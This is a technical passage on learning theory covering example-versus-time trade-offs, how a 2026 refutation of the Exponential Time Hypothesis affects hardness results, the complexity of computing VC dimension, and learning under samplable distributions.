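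A learner with unlimited time can try every key, so it needs at most 1,867 examples at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. A polynomial-time learner cannot predict the pseudorandom part without the key, so it has to collect the key's 128 bits from the rare examples. This takes about 695 rare examples on average, or about 695,000 examples in total. If the rare examples were ten times rarer, the polynomial-time learner would need ten times as many examples in total, but the bound for the learner with unlimited time would still be 1,867.

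In the simplified version, the number of examples a learner needs is not sharply defined, because after 100,000 examples it has seen about 69 of the key's 128 bits and has only 2⁵⁹ keys left to try. To fix this, Decatur and colleagues encode the key with a randomized code, so that a small fraction of the encoded bits gives no information about the key, while a nearly complete set is enough to recover it.

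If one-way functions exist, this method gives gaps of any polynomial size. For every polynomial p(n) ≥ n, there is a class that a learner with unlimited computing time can learn from O(n/ε) examples under every distribution, while polynomial-time learners need on the order of p(n)/ε examples.

Noise in the labels can also create a gap between the numbers of examples that fast and slow learners need. Decatur and colleagues construct a class for which, at a fixed ε, both need about n⁴ examples when the labels are exact. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, the slow learner still needs about n⁴, but the fast one needs about n⁶.

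### A class built from satisfiability

Blanc and colleagues proved a trade-off between examples and computing time, assuming only that RP differs from NP. Their concepts also contain a hidden secret, but it is the solution to an NP-complete problem.

Each concept belongs to one formula φ. An input consists of a formula, written in bits, and a position i. If the input's formula is not φ, the label is 0. If it is φ, the label is the i-th bit of an encoding of φ's first satisfying assignment in numerical order. The encoding uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can recover the assignment even if some bits are wrong. If φ has no satisfying assignment, the concept labels every input 0.

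For example, let φ be

(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c) AND (NOT b OR NOT c).

With the values of a, b and c written in that order, the assignments 000 and 001 make the first clause false, and 010 makes all three clauses true. A simple code consists of the three bits followed by the sums a + b, a + c and b + c modulo 2, so 010 becomes 010101. The concept for φ therefore labels (φ, 2), (φ, 4) and (φ, 6) with 1 and every other input with 0.

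A learner with unlimited time needs only one positive example. If it sees (φ, 4) with the label 1, it knows that the target is the concept for φ, because every other concept labels that input 0. It then tries the eight assignments, finds 010 and encodes it to get all the labels. If the sample contains no positive example, the learner labels every input 0. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 93 examples are enough, however long the formula is. If positive inputs have a probability of at least 5%, one appears in the sample with probability at least 99%, and if they are rarer, labeling every input 0 has an error below 5%.

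The class has VC dimension 1. If two inputs contain different formulas, no concept labels both of them 1. If they contain the same formula, every concept except that formula's own labels both of them 0, so the class realizes at most two of the four possible labellings.

A fast learner can ignore the clauses, memorize the positive examples and answer 0 on every other input. This works because the number of positive inputs is at most the length of the encoding, so the learner soon sees most of the ones likely to appear. It would fail if inputs never recurred. For a formula with 1,000 variables and a 2,000-bit encoding, the learner can output at most 2²⁰⁰⁰ different hypotheses, so the bound for finite classes gives 27,818 examples. That is about 300 times as many as the slow learner needs, but the slow learner may have to try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰¹.

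### Why a fast learner cannot manage with few examples

Suppose there is a fast learner for this class that needs only m examples. The following procedure uses it to decide whether a formula φ is satisfiable.

1. Pick m positions at random.
2. Guess a label for φ at each of these positions, and give the learner the resulting examples.
3. Evaluate the learner's hypothesis on φ at every position, and decode the string this gives.
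4. Check whether the decoded assignment satisfies φ. If it does, answer "satisfiable".
5. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the next guess. If all 2^m guesses fail, answer "unsatisfiable".

With the small formula above, let m be 2 and let the positions be 2 and 5. One of the four guesses is the correct pair of labels, 1 and 0. Given these labels, the learner might return a hypothesis whose labels at the six positions are 011101. Any two codewords of the simple code differ in at least three positions, so the decoder can correct one error. It changes the third bit and recovers 010, which satisfies φ. The other guesses may produce strings that do not satisfy φ, but the check rejects them.

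Adding the clauses (a OR c) and (NOT a OR b) would make φ unsatisfiable, because they rule out 010 and 101, its only two satisfying assignments. No string could then pass the check, whatever the learner returned. The procedure errs only on satisfiable formulas, and only if the learner fails on the correct labels, so it has the one-sided error that the definition of RP allows.

The code is necessary because a PAC learner may make mistakes. If the labels were the bits of the assignment itself, a hypothesis with a 5% error could get 50 of 1,000 bits wrong. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose those 50, too many to try.

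The procedure takes about 2^m times as long as the learner, where m is the number of examples the learner needs, plus the time for decoding and checking. If the learner needs 20 examples, the procedure runs it about a million times, however long the formula is. If m grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the formula in bits, 2^m is a polynomial in n. With a polynomial-time learner that used O(log n) examples, the procedure would therefore solve satisfiability in randomized polynomial time, and RP would equal NP.

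### The general theorem

The construction works for any problem in NP, with the proof of a "yes" in place of the satisfying assignment. Longer proofs give larger gaps. In its general form, the theorem applies to every growth function p(n) ≥ n, where n is the number of bits needed to name a concept. For each p(n) there is a class with three properties:

- Its VC dimension is 1, and a learner that takes time 2^(O(p(n))) needs only O(1) examples.
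- Suppose that some problem has proofs that a machine can check in p(n) steps, but no randomized algorithm solves it in time t(n). Then every learner for the class that uses O(log t(n)) examples needs time of at least (t(n)/p(n)) to some constant power.
- A learner that uses O(p(n)) examples needs only O(p(n)) time.

If RP ≠ NP, taking p(n) = n gives a class that a linear-time learner can learn from O(n) examples but no polynomial-time learner can learn from O(log n). The theorem does not rule out a polynomial-time learner that uses, for example, √n examples, because trying all 2^(√n) guesses would take more than polynomial time.

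Pitt and Valiant had observed one direction of the link between learning and NP, and the theorem also gives the other. RP equals NP exactly when every NP-enumerable class has a polynomial-time learner whose number of examples is proportional to the VC dimension. The satisfiability class is NP-enumerable, because an NP oracle can find the first satisfying assignment bit by bit. If RP differs from NP, this class has no such learner. Its VC dimension is 1 for every n, so any number of examples that depends only on the VC dimension is a constant, and O(log n) eventually exceeds every constant.

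These lower bounds apply to improper learners, for which the 2008 barrier of Applebaum, Barak and Xiao seemed to rule out NP-hardness results. The barrier concerns reductions that turn a problem into sources of labelled examples, run a learner on them, and use its hypotheses only by evaluating them. The procedure above is such a reduction, but it avoids the barrier because most of its guesses at the labels are wrong and it relies on one being right. A random guess is right about once in a million times with 20 examples, but only once in 2²⁷⁸¹⁸ times with the 27,818 examples of the memorizing learner. The reduction therefore applies only to learners that use few examples, while the barrier concerns learners that may draw any polynomial number.

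Blanc and colleagues also prove two variants. In one, all inputs are equally likely and no longer contain the formula. Each example then gives one bit of the encoded proof, and an unlimited learner needs O(n) examples to work out which formula the target belongs to. Fast learners therefore need many more examples than unlimited ones only if the proofs are much longer than n. The other variant is for online learning, where a learner must label each input before it sees the correct label. A slow learner for the satisfiability class makes one mistake in total, because it answers 0 until the first positive input and then computes the remaining labels. If RP differs from NP, no learner that takes polynomial time per input can limit its mistakes to a constant.

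### What the refutation of ETH changes

The theorem gives a much sharper trade-off under the randomized version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, states that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in time 2^(cn). The randomized version extends this to randomized algorithms. If it holds, there is a constant δ > 0 (unrelated to the allowed chance of failure) such that no learner for the satisfiability class can run in time 2^(δn) using at most δn examples. Since O(n) examples allow learning in linear time, multiplying the sample size by a constant would reduce the time from exponential to linear.

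On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm, found with AI, that refutes ETH, and Anthropic released another refutation. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm decides k-SAT for every fixed k in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. It also counts the satisfying assignments. A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, establishes a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH.

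These results will not make learning the satisfiability class faster in practice. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, but very slowly. Ignoring the hidden constant and taking logarithms to base 2, it is three quarters of n when n = 2⁶⁴, and half of n when n = 2²⁵⁶, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. The hidden constant delays the gain much further. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) lists a note by Stefan Szeider whose title equates OpenAI's algorithm with exhaustive search for sizes below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹.

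However, the assumption behind the sharp trade-off no longer holds, and the trade-off itself is false for this class. The slow learner can replace its exhaustive search with the new algorithm, fixing the variables one at a time to find the first satisfying assignment. It then learns from 93 examples, and for every δ > 0 its running time is below 2^(δn) once n is large enough.

The assumption behind the largest gaps has failed too. Blanc and colleagues had obtained a sharp threshold of order p(n) examples by assuming that some problems with proofs checkable in p(n) steps take randomized time 2^(Ω(p(n))), meaning exponential in p(n). Fortnow reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that the new algorithm solves any problem with proofs checkable in T steps in time

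2^(O(T (log log T)³ / √log T)),

which is less than exponential in T.

The version that assumes RP ≠ NP is unaffected, because the new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time. Decatur and colleagues did not assume ETH in proving their cryptographic trade-offs.

One could also try to recover the sharp version from Subset Sum, the problem of whether some of k given numbers add up to a given total. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm does not help with this problem. The best algorithms for it still take time about 2^(k/2). A class built from Subset Sum would have proofs of k bits, one for each number. If Subset Sum needs time exponential in k, the same argument suggests that fast learners need a number of examples proportional to k. But this relies on an assumption about a single problem, and Blanc and colleagues do not discuss this approach.

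### The Satisfiability Hypothesis as a replacement

In 1990, nine years before ETH, Stearns and Hunt proposed a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). It states that no algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0. The new algorithm is consistent with SH because n log log n/√log n eventually exceeds n^(1−c) for every constant c > 0.

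*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that SH is equivalent to the statement that 3-SAT on n variables has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0. The equivalence is not obvious, because a formula can be much longer than its number of variables. With 1,000 variables, there are more than a billion possible clauses of three literals. The proof splits a long formula into 2^(O(n^(1−d))) formulas on the same variables, and the original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of them is. Each has about n^(1+Cd) clauses, where C is a fixed constant. If d is small enough, an algorithm that is fast on short formulas can solve all the pieces and still be fast on the original.

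Many lower bounds that relied on ETH still hold under SH with a slightly smaller exponent. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses into an instance of size s² of another problem. ETH would have ruled out solving that problem in time 2^(o(√N)), where N is the instance size, and SH rules out time 2^(N^(1/2−c)) for every c > 0. Brunner and colleagues prove that the same holds for randomized algorithms under a randomized version of SH. Reductions to learning need the randomized version because learners draw random examples.

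Using randomized SH as the hypothesis in the theorem about the satisfiability class gives a new trade-off between examples and running time. If a learner used n^(1−c) examples and ran in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for some constant c > 0, the guessing procedure would decide satisfiability in randomized time 2^(O(n^(1−c))), which contradicts the hypothesis. A polynomial-time learner would therefore need more than n^(1−c) examples for every c > 0, compared with the O(n) that suffice. This trade-off is an inference from the published reduction. Blanc and colleagues wrote before the refutation and state only the versions for RP ≠ NP and for exponential-time assumptions.

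The inferred threshold is almost as high as the original one, but the jump in running time is smaller. Stronger hypotheses would narrow the remaining gap. Brunner and colleagues describe a family of hypotheses proposed by Xiaoyu Li, one for each c, that randomized satisfiability algorithms need more than 2^(L/(log L)^c) time on formulas of length L. The new algorithms refute the hypotheses for c below 1/2 and leave them open for larger c. If one of these hypotheses is true, the number of examples needed rises to within a power of log n of the upper bound. If SH fails but satisfiability still needs about 2^(√L) time, the same calculation gives a threshold of about √n examples.

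### Other learning results that relied on ETH

A lower bound still holds when the assumption is changed to SH only if its reduction is fast enough. Under SH, 3-SAT takes longer than 2^(n^(1−c)), so a reduction that takes longer than this proves nothing. The same paper, published a few months before the refutation, contains one result whose reduction is fast enough and one whose reduction is too slow.

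*ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) studies learning monotone formulas, which use AND and OR but no negation. The learner may return a monotone circuit, which can reuse intermediate results. Assuming randomized ETH, learning monotone formulas of size N on N variables takes time N^(Ω(log N)), even if the circuit can be as large as N^((log N)^(1−a)) for a constant a > 0.

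The reduction starts from a 3-SAT formula F with n variables. It builds a second formula encoding the claim that F has a short proof of unsatisfiability of a particular shape, and converts this second formula into a distribution over labelled examples with N input bits, where log N is proportional to √n. If F is satisfiable, some monotone formula of size N fits every example. If F is unsatisfiable, no monotone circuit of size below N^(Ω(log N)) does much better than guessing. Running a learner and testing its answer on fresh examples therefore shows whether F is satisfiable.

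Since (log N)² is proportional to n, a learner running in time N^(o(log N)) would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)). Under randomized SH, the same calculation excludes learners running in time N^((log N)^(1−c)), for every c > 0. The reduction takes only 2^(O(√n)) time, which is far below the limit. The resulting bound has a slightly smaller exponent but still excludes polynomial time. This too is an inference, since the paper considers only ETH.

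The second result of Cavalar and colleagues is about much smaller formulas, of size (log N)^(O(log log N)), which can depend on only a few of the N variables. The lower bound under randomized ETH was N^(Ω(log log N)). This reduction takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), and n/log n exceeds n^(1−c) for every c > 0 once n is large enough, so SH gives no bound.

The result may still be true, because the reduction remains faster than the best known 3-SAT algorithm. The new algorithms do not rule out that 3-SAT needs randomized time 2^(Ω(n/√log n)). If it does, the same reduction gives a lower bound of about N^(√(log log N)), which is still superpolynomial.

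A 2023 result by Koch, Strassle and Tan probably has the same problem. Nader Bshouty describes it in an abstract among ECCC's *Reports tagged with Distribution-free learning*. Assuming randomized ETH, no learner that must output a DNF formula can learn size-s DNF formulas, size-s decision trees, or juntas with log s relevant variables in time of about n^(log log s), where n is the number of variables. When s is about as large as n, a bound of this form can come from an exponential lower bound for 3-SAT only if the learning problem has at least about 2^(v/log v) input bits, where v is the number of 3-SAT variables. Writing down one example would then take longer than SH allows. This argument relies on the form of the bound, and a different proof might avoid the problem.

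The loss matters less for juntas and decision trees, because Vardi's LWE-based bounds do not depend on ETH. Under his stronger assumption, the exponent these bounds exclude eventually exceeds log log N. The bounds also apply to DNF formulas, since a decision tree with N leaves can be written as a DNF formula with at most N terms, one for each leaf labeled 1.

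## How to construct a hard distribution, and why one can be infeasible to find

Standard PAC requires a learner to succeed under every distribution, so one hard distribution is enough to make a class hard to learn. For conjunctions and many other simple classes, such a distribution is easy to write down and sample from. For a class given as a large table or a circuit, finding one may take more than polynomial time. For some classes, a hard distribution exists, but no polynomial-size circuit can sample from it.

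### One common input and many rare ones

Conjunctions on 100 variables shatter the set of 100 records that each contain a single 0. A conjunction can reject any subset of these records and accept the rest by including only the variables that are 0 in the rejected ones.

In *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues turn any shattered set into a hard distribution by giving one member probability 1 − 8ε and dividing the remaining 8ε equally among the others. For a shattered set of 100 records and ε = 0.05, one record has probability 60% and each of the other 99 has about 0.4%.

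Let r be the number of rare records. If the set is as large as possible, r is one less than the VC dimension. The proof that r/(32ε) examples are too few has four steps.

1. Choose the target at random. The common record gets the label 1, and a coin toss decides the label of each rare record. The class contains every target that can result, because it shatters the set.
2. The sample carries no information about the labels of rare records that do not appear in it, so any hypothesis mislabels half of them on average. If at most half of the rare records appear, the average error is at least (r/4) × (8ε/r) = 2ε.
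3. The rare records have a total probability of 8ε, so they cannot contribute more than 8ε to the error. A quantity that is never above 8ε and averages at least 2ε must exceed ε with probability at least 1/7.
4. A sample of r/(32ε) examples contains r/4 draws of rare records on average. By a Chernoff bound, it contains r/2 or more with probability at most e^(−r/12), which is at most 0.92.

Averaged over the targets, the learner therefore fails with probability at least 0.08/7, or about 1.1%. For some target, the failure probability is at least this average, so no learner can achieve δ = 1% with this many examples. The argument holds for any amount of computing time and any form of answer. The same distribution is hard for every learner, though the target depends on the learner.

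For the conjunctions, the bound is 99/(32 × 0.05), or 62 examples. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not seriously try to optimize the constant, and Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved it by a factor of 8/3, which gives 165. A direct calculation for this distribution shows that the average error after m examples is at least 0.2 × (1 − 0.4/99)^m, which falls to 5% only after 343 examples. The bound for finite classes guarantees success after 2,290.

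The common record is included to waste the learner's draws. If all 100 records were equally likely, 230 examples would reduce the average error to 5%, and 390 would reduce it to 1%. With the common record, reducing the average error to 1% takes 1,715 examples, because only 8% of the draws are then rare records. The number of examples therefore grows as 1/ε rather than ln(1/ε).

Drawing from this distribution takes a biased coin and a random number between 1 and 99. The same construction, applied to the records with exactly three 0s, gives the lower bound for 3-CNF formulas. In both cases, a person found the shattered set by looking at the structure of the class.

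### Finding a shattered set by computer

Suppose instead that the class is given as a table with a row for each input, a column for each concept, and the labels as entries. An algorithm that looks for a hard distribution has to find a large shattered set of rows.

Shattering d inputs requires at least 2^d different concepts, so a class with 1,000 concepts can shatter at most nine inputs. With 1,000 inputs, there are about 2.7 × 10²¹ sets of nine to check. For n concepts and n inputs, this exhaustive search takes time n^(O(log n)), which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

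In *On Limited Nondeterminism and the Complexity of the V-C Dimension*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1996) defined LOGNP, a class that resembles NP but allows only very short proofs, and showed that computing the VC dimension of a table is complete for it. In the example, the proof that the table has VC dimension at least 9 is a list of nine inputs with 10-bit names, which takes 90 bits. If computing the VC dimension were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have an algorithm with running time n^(O(log n)), which few researchers expect. Bazgan and colleagues (2019) therefore call it a good candidate for a problem that is neither in P nor NP-complete. *Complexity of Computing Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* relates the problem to satisfiability for long formulas with only about (log n)² variables.

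The VC dimension of some tables is easy to compute. If each concept gives the label 1 to at most 20 inputs, a search only has to check subsets of each concept's positive inputs, because some concept must label every input in the shattered set 1. With 1,000 concepts, this leaves about a billion subsets. *The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension* (Foucaud, Mc Inerney et al., 2025) shows that the problem is tractable under this kind of limit. If each input has the label 1 under only a few concepts, an efficient algorithm finds the dimension to within 1. The paper also proves that these are essentially the only structural limits of this type that help.

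A shattered set of half the maximum size would be good enough for designing a hard distribution, since it gives half the lower bound. But Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) proved in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* that, assuming randomized ETH, approximating the VC dimension to within a factor slightly below 2 takes time n^((log n)^(1−o(1))), almost as long as the exhaustive search.

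ETH was refuted in October 2026, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) can replace it here. The reduction turns a formula of length L into a table of size n = 2^(L^(1/2+o(1))). An algorithm that approximated the VC dimension in time n^((log n)^(1−c)), for some constant c > 0, would therefore decide satisfiability in randomized time 2^(L^(1−c/2+o(1))), which randomized SH rules out. This bound is an inference from the published reduction. It has nearly the same form as the old bound, which already allowed for a small loss in the exponent.

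*Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) gives a simpler argument that relies on the planted clique hypothesis instead of ETH. Take a random graph on N vertices in which each pair is joined with probability 1/2. The hypothesis states that, for some constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell such a graph from one in which all pairs within a hidden group of N^c vertices have also been joined.

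The argument uses bicliques, which are groups of t inputs and 2^t concepts in a table such that every concept labels every input 1. Large bicliques are known to be hard to detect under this hypothesis. Replacing each 1 in the table with a 0 with probability 1/2 turns the detection problem into one about VC dimension.

- If the original table has a biclique with t = 20, the replacement turns it into a block of random bits with 20 inputs and 1,048,576 concepts. Take any ten of these inputs. They have 1,024 possible labellings, and each appears about 1,024 times on average, so the class almost certainly shatters them.
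- If the new table shatters 40 inputs, pick 20 of them. For each of the 2²⁰ ways of labelling the other 20, some concept labels the chosen 20 all 1. These concepts form a biclique, which the original table must also have contained, because the replacement only removes 1s.

An algorithm that estimated the VC dimension well enough would therefore detect large bicliques. If the planted clique hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the VC dimension of a table to within any constant factor.

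Most concept classes are too large to describe with a table. The table for conjunctions on 100 variables would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows and about 3¹⁰⁰ columns. A more natural description is a circuit that takes the name of a concept and an input, and computes the label. Schaefer (1996) proved in *Deciding the Vapnik-Cervonenkis dimension is Σ3p-complete* that computing the VC dimension from such a description is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. The three levels correspond to the three parts of the definition of having VC dimension at least d: *there is* a set of d inputs such that *for every* labelling *there is* a concept that produces it. Manurangsi and Rubinstein note that even deciding whether the dimension is 0 is NP-hard.

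*On the Complexity of Approximating the VC Dimension* (Mossel and Umans, 2002) shows that approximating the dimension within any constant factor below 2 remains at the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Approximating it within a factor of 2 is easier, because a randomized checker can verify a claim about the dimension with the help of a powerful but untrusted prover. The prover names d inputs, the checker picks a random labelling of them, and the prover must present a concept that produces that labelling. If the prover can do this for more than half of the labellings, Sauer's lemma implies that the class shatters at least d/2 of the inputs. Problems that can be verified by a short exchange like this form the class AM, which contains NP and lies within the second level of the hierarchy. Computing even a very crude estimate of the dimension is still AM-hard.

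The table summarizes these results. An entry of "none" means that the result is a completeness or hardness statement without a further hypothesis.

| Class given as | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| n × n table | exact answer in time n^(O(log n)) | none |
| n × n table | exact answer is LOGNP-complete | none |
| n × n table | a factor slightly below 2 takes time n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) | randomized ETH, now refuted; randomized SH gives nearly the same bound |
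| n × n table | no constant factor in polynomial time | planted clique |
| n × n table | no factor of o(log n) in polynomial time | Gap-ETH, which is stronger than ETH and so also refuted; or a stronger planted clique hypothesis |
| circuit | exact answer is complete for the third level | none |
| circuit | any constant factor below 2 is hard for the third level | none |
| circuit | a factor of 2 is possible in AM | none |

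These results apply to algorithms that must handle any class, so a person may still be able to find a shattered set for a particular class.

### The worst distribution as a strategy in a game

Another way to construct a hard distribution starts from a fixed target and set of candidate rules. Suppose the target is x₁ AND x₂, and the rules are the constants 0 and 1, the bits x₁ and x₂, and their negations. One player chooses a distribution over the four inputs, the other chooses a rule, and the first player's payoff is the rule's error.

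The best distribution gives probability 1/3 to each of 11, 10 and 01, and none to 00. The rules 0, x₁ and x₂ are each wrong on one of these three inputs, and each remaining rule is wrong on two, so every rule has an error of at least 1/3. The second player can guarantee an error of at most 1/3 by choosing uniformly at random among 0, x₁ and x₂, because at most one of the three is wrong on any input.

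John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the two guarantees always coincide in a game with finitely many options:

max over D of min over h of error(h) = min over Q of max over x of Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], for h drawn from Q.

D is a distribution over inputs, and Q is a distribution over rules. If for every D some rule has error below 1/2, then there is a single Q that puts less than half its weight on wrong rules for every input. A majority vote weighted by Q labels every input correctly. In the example, the majority of 0, x₁ and x₂ equals x₁ AND x₂.

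If no weighted vote of the rules matches the target on every input, the theorem gives a distribution under which no rule does better than guessing. For the target "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1", this is the uniform distribution, since each of the six rules is right on two of the four inputs.

Boosting finds these strategies step by step. It starts with equal weights on the examples, finds a rule with low weighted error, reduces the weights of the examples that the rule gets right, and repeats. If there is always a rule with a weighted error of at most 40%, 346 rounds are enough for a vote of the chosen rules to label all 1,000 examples correctly. Otherwise, the weights move towards a distribution that is hard for all the rules.

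The worst distribution over all 100-bit records would need 2¹⁰⁰ weights, too many for any computer to store. Boosting keeps weights only for the records in the sample, so it finds the worst distribution over the sample.

There is always a nearly optimal distribution with a short description. One way to build it is to draw k records from the worst distribution and use the uniform distribution over them. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, if k is slightly larger than ln|H|/(2 × 0.05²), it is likely that no rule's error falls by more than 0.05 for any of the |H| rules. For the 41,395,200 candidates of the 3-junta search, this takes about 3,500 records. A circuit can store them and return one at random, although finding the right ones may be infeasible.

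A distribution over 3,500 records can be hard for every 3-junta at once but easy for a learner that may return any function, because that learner can draw enough examples to see most of the records and memorize their labels. To be hard for this learner, a distribution must keep producing new records whose labels do not follow from the labels already seen.

### Sets that small samplers mostly miss

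A sampler is a circuit that turns uniformly random bits into a draw from a distribution, and its size is the number of its gates. Standard PAC allows distributions that have no polynomial-size sampler. In 1993, Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton considered a variant called samplable PAC, in which the learner has to succeed only on distributions that have a polynomial-size sampler. The learner is not given the sampler, but its running time may depend on the sampler's size.

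*Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) shows that requiring the distribution to be efficiently samplable can reduce the number of examples needed from exponential to polynomial. The construction uses a set H of inputs that small samplers cannot sample from well.

A small sampler can always land in H by storing one member and returning it every time. A circuit with s gates can store about s/n members if inputs have n bits, so the definition ignores a limited number of points. A distribution (ε, k)-misses H if the probability of H is below ε after some k points are removed from it. H (ε, k)-evades samplers of size s if every distribution that has a sampler of size s (ε, k)-misses H. A small sampler can therefore do little better than memorize some members of an evasive set.

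A random set has this property. To build H, we include each n-bit input independently with probability p ≤ ε/2. Under any fixed distribution, at most k inputs have probability 1/k or more, and the definition allows us to remove them. Each remaining input adds less than 1/k to the probability of H, and the expected total is at most p. By a Chernoff bound, the total reaches ε with probability at most e^(−εk/6).

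At most s^(O(n+s)) circuits have size s, so a union bound over them succeeds once k is of order (s log s)/ε. The same argument bounds the number of examples needed for a finite class, with candidate hypotheses in place of samplers.

The concept class consists of all functions that are 0 outside H. They can take any values inside H, so the class shatters H, and its VC dimension is the size of H. If H contains 2^(n/2) inputs, standard PAC learning needs a number of examples exponential in n. A hard distribution puts most of its weight on one member of H and spreads the rest over the others.

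In samplable PAC, a very simple learner succeeds. It stores the label of every input in its sample and answers 0 everywhere else. It never makes a mistake outside H, and it errs on a member of H only if the member was not in the sample. An input with probability q is missing from m examples with probability (1 − q)^m, so it contributes at most q(1 − q)^m to the average error. This is never more than about 1/(em), where e ≈ 2.718. The k heaviest members of H therefore contribute at most k/(em) in total, and the rest of H contributes less than ε, which gives

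average error ≤ ε + k/(em).

The learner does not need to know H or recognize its heavy members. With m of order k/ε, the average error is of order ε, and the total number of examples is of order (s log s)/ε².

Suppose the inputs are 100-bit records and H contains 1% of them, or about 1.3 × 10²⁸. If the distribution is generated by a sampler with up to a million gates and ε = 0.05, a crude count of such circuits gives k ≈ 3.7 billion. About 27 billion examples then reduce the average error to at most 10%. In standard PAC, which allows any distribution, the lower bound for an error of 10% is about 4 × 10²⁷ examples.

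The 27 billion is probably a large overestimate, since a million-gate circuit can store only about 10,000 records. The true number must still grow with the size s of the sampler, because it can store about s/n members of H, and the class realizes every labelling of them.

The class in this example has no pattern to find, but the learner succeeds because samplable distributions rarely produce inputs on which it has to guess.

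### A sharp jump in difficulty

A modest increase in the sampler's size can make a class hard to learn. For every s ≥ n, Blanc and colleagues construct a class that needs a polynomial number of examples under distributions with samplers of size s, but an exponential number under some distribution with a sampler of size O(sn log s). For 100-bit records and s = 1,000,000, the factor n log s is about 2,000, ignoring constants.

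H can be constructed with less randomness by taking a polynomial with random coefficients over a finite field with 2ⁿ elements and letting H be its values at a long list of points. If the polynomial has d coefficients, any d of these values behave as independent random inputs. This is enough for the union bound over small samplers when d is of order s log s. A larger circuit can draw uniformly from H by storing all the coefficients and evaluating the polynomial at a random point from the list.

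This matters for boosting, which runs its rule-finder on a series of reweighted distributions. A sampler for a reweighted distribution generally has to contain the original sampler and the rules found so far, so it is larger. A rule-finder that works only for samplers up to a fixed size may therefore fail partway through boosting.

### A hard class of efficient functions

Most functions in the class built from a random H need exponentially large circuits. This is unavoidable, because circuits with s gates have a VC dimension of only about s, up to logarithmic factors. Learning problems with efficiently computable targets therefore cannot have the same gap in the number of examples, only a gap in computing time.

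Blanc and colleagues prove that such a gap exists under two assumptions. One is that one-way functions exist that even attackers with stored advice cannot invert. The other is their own conjecture that explicit evasive sets exist. Such a set H has more than polynomially many members, and a polynomial-size circuit can check membership in it. For some constant c, samplers of any polynomial size s miss H except for at most s^c points.

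Each function in the class labels an input in H with the output of a pseudorandom function under a secret key, and labels every other input 0. Polynomial-size circuits can compute these functions because they can both check membership in H and evaluate the pseudorandom function.

The learner that memorizes its sample still works under every samplable distribution, but under the uniform distribution over H, no polynomial-time learner does much better than guessing. If one did with m examples, an attacker who had stored m + 1 members of H could train it on the first m and check its prediction for the last. This test, essentially the same as the one for unrestricted inputs, would break the pseudorandom family.

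No small sampler can provide a long supply of new members of H, so the attacker needs stored ones. The one-way functions must therefore resist attackers with advice. The resulting lower bound is superpolynomial, and Blanc and colleagues note that an exponential one would need stronger versions of both assumptions. The refutation of ETH does not contradict the versions they use, which concern only polynomial-size circuits.

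A rough example of an explicit evasive set is the set of 100-bit records whose hash under a standard function such as SHA-256 begins with 49 zeros. It should have about 2⁵¹ members. Checking a record takes one evaluation of the hash function, but finding a new member seems to take about 2⁴⁹ attempts, or more than 500 trillion. A sampler with a million gates could apparently do little except store members found in advance, though nobody has proved this for any real hash function.

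Proving that explicit evasive sets exist would also prove that P ≠ NP. Mark Jerrum, Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1986 that an algorithm with an NP oracle can sample almost uniformly from the inputs that a given circuit accepts, giving each input a probability within 10% of the uniform one. If P equalled NP, the algorithm would not need the oracle, so a polynomial-size circuit could sample from H this way. After the removal of any half of H, the circuit would still output an element of the other half with probability at least 45%, so H would not be evasive.

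The converse is not known. P could differ from NP even if every set that a small circuit recognizes had a small sampler, as long as those samplers were hard to find.

### What happens relative to an oracle

An unconditional proof is out of reach, so complexity theorists often ask whether a statement holds when every circuit can also query an oracle, which can be any function. A random oracle is a function whose values are chosen by independent coin tosses. Blanc and colleagues prove that explicit evasive sets exist relative to a random oracle. One-way functions also exist in that setting, so samplable PAC is separated from standard PAC there without further assumptions.

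The proof resembles the hash example. An n-bit input belongs to H if roughly n/2 specified oracle answers about it are all 1. For 100-bit inputs, there are 49 such answers, so each new input belongs to H with probability 2^(−49).

Suppose a sampler of size s = 2²⁰ did not miss H, meaning that it would still land in H with probability at least ε = 1/s after any k points were removed. Until k members had turned up, each draw would then produce a new one with probability at least 1/s, so 2ks draws would contain k different members with probability at least 1/2. Each draw makes at most s oracle queries, so the search would take about 2ks² = 2⁴¹k queries, not counting the checks. But finding k members takes about 2⁴⁹k queries on average.

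The probability of such luck falls exponentially with k. When k is of order s^1.01 and n is large enough, this probability is small enough for a union bound over all samplers of size s. The union bound is needed because a sampler may store information about this particular oracle.

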